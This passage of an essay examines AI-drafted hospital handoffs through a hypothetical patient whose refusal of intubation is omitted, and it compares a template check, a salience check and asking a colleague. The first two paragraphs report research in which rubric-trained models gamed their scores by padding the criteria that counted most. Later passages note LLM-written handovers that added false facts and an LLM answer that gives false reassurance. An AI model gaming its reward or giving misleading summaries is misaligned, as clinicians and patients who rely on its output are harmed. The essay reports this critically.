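Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the harm to what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to how the points are combined. Regrouping recovered only part of the loss, so both explanations may be right. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also describe both an imbalance among criteria and gaps in what they cover. In their experiments, models favoured the qualities that many criteria covered, and scores for some others fell as the total rose. They try to fill the gaps by inferring missing qualities from overall preferences between answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly hiding some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder to tailor answers to the list but doesn't add missing criteria.

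The damage isn't inevitable. Performance on writing tasks improved under the same kind of training, and a Qwen model that learned from sample answers instead of rubric scores ended at 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, above the untrained model. All of these results come from small models that answered questions and were judged by LLMs, and none come from handoffs. They are still a reason not to train a handoff tool on I-PASS scores alone, because it could learn to write a lot under every heading, and a night doctor with two minutes per patient might not get to the most important information.

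### An open field, and someone to ask

OmitEHR and CARE search the written record, so they can't find something Dr Weiss heard in a corridor. Only he or the nurse who told him can supply it.

Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, tested a way to combine a person's own report with a software log. People worked on simulated tasks under time pressure and with interruptions, then wrote a free-text report for whoever would take over. The software, which had logged what they did, turned the report and the log into a common list of facts, recorded the source of each fact, and detected conflicts between the two accounts. An LLM then wrote the handover from the result.

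Across 13 handovers, the combined version preserved more useful information than the log or the person's report alone. An LLM given only both sources and a request for a handover preserved about as much but introduced substantially more false information. The people's reports also contained a lot of advice on strategy, which the scoring didn't credit because it counted only facts about the state of the tasks.

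The evidence is limited because the tasks weren't clinical and nobody took over from these handovers. Bishop and colleagues estimated how much searching a report would have saved someone taking over. The result still supports keeping a free-text field next to an AI draft and passing on what it contains under the writer's name, instead of letting the model blend it into the summary. If the record lists no limits on treatment and Dr Weiss writes that Mrs Haller refuses a tube, Dr Pereira needs to see both statements and who made each.

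The field needs a better prompt than "other", such as "What do you know about this patient that isn't in the record?", because the software cannot find facts that aren't in the record. A blank would still be ambiguous, but if everyone had to write something, people would soon just write "nil", and the doctors in Atlanta already resented filling in a form for every stable patient.

If a handoff omits a fact, the receiver can recover it by asking somebody present who knows it, but not by reading the handoff back. AI drafts may make it less likely that such a person is present. If Dr Weiss approves a draft at seven and goes home, Dr Pereira has nobody to ask when he reads it at eight. He could ask an LLM with access to the record, but its answer would be limited to what the record contains.

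No study seems to have tested receivers' questions as a check on AI-written handoffs. The closest evidence comes from the CARE trial, in which clinicians found 22% of the omissions in addition to those the software had flagged. But they had 11 minutes per summary and had been told to look for omissions, so a doctor during a shift change will probably find fewer.

### Three checks on Mrs Haller's handoff

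Suppose an LLM drafts Mrs Haller's handoff with the same entries that Dr Weiss wrote, and Dr Pereira reads it back correctly. The handoff still omits Mrs Haller's refusal of a breathing tube.

The result of each check depends on whether the nurse wrote down that refusal. In one version of the case, she typed it into her notes at ten past four, and in the other she only told Dr Weiss.

The template check takes a second. All five slots have specific entries, so it raises no alarm and misses the refusal in both versions.

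The salience check can work only if the nurse typed the note and the sentence about the refusal ranks high enough. In the review of OmitEHR, a quarter of the top 100 sentences were missing from the AI summary, leaving about 25 candidates per patient, and clinicians saw the first ten. If missing sentences are spread evenly through the ranking, the refusal has to be among roughly the top 40 sentences of the whole record for clinicians to see it. A handoff is shorter than a hospital course and leaves out more. If half of the top 100 were missing, the refusal would have to be in the top 20.

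It may not rank that high. If doctors usually mention a patient's wishes only after a formal discussion, the model will have learned that pattern and may give a remark in a nursing note a low score. Dr Pereira would also have to read the nine other sentences on the screen. At the rates from the review, four to seven of the ten would be false alarms, depending on whether one clinician or both had to confirm an omission. For 20 patients, that makes 200 sentences to read, including 80 to 140 false alarms. A check like CARE would be more likely to flag the refusal, but on a long record it would also flag more than half of the other sentences.

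In the third check, Dr Pereira asks Dr Weiss, "If she gets worse, would she want to go to intensive care?" This works in both versions, provided that Dr Weiss is still there and remembers. For most of the 20 patients the answer will be "yes, everything", so asking will rarely turn up anything new. If each question takes 15 seconds, asking about all 20 patients adds five minutes to the handoff.

| Check | Refusal is in the nurse's notes | Refusal was only spoken | Cost |
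|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Misses it | Misses it | No false alarms |
| Salience, ten sentences shown | Catches it if it ranks high enough | Misses it | Four to seven false alarms per patient |
| Question to Dr Weiss | Catches it if he remembers | Catches it if he remembers | About 15 seconds per patient, mostly for nothing new |
| Same question to an LLM with the record | Probably catches it | May answer that there are no limits on treatment | A few seconds, and possibly false reassurance |

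The last row shows the most dangerous outcome. A doctor who reads "no limits on treatment recorded" may take it to mean that Mrs Haller wants everything done, when it means only that nobody wrote anything down.

The question to Dr Weiss also has a weakness. If every receiver asks it about every patient, it becomes another slot in the template. It is a useful slot, because nearly every patient has some view, but it won't reveal that the wife of the man in the next bed brings this patient sleeping tablets. To find that out, Dr Pereira needs an open question, such as "What else do you know about him that isn't written down?", and a colleague with time to think about the answer.

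If Dr Weiss mentions the refusal, Dr Pereira can use the visit he already planned for midnight to ask Mrs Haller, while she is awake enough to answer, what she would accept if her breathing gets worse. He can then write down her answer before he has to call intensive care.
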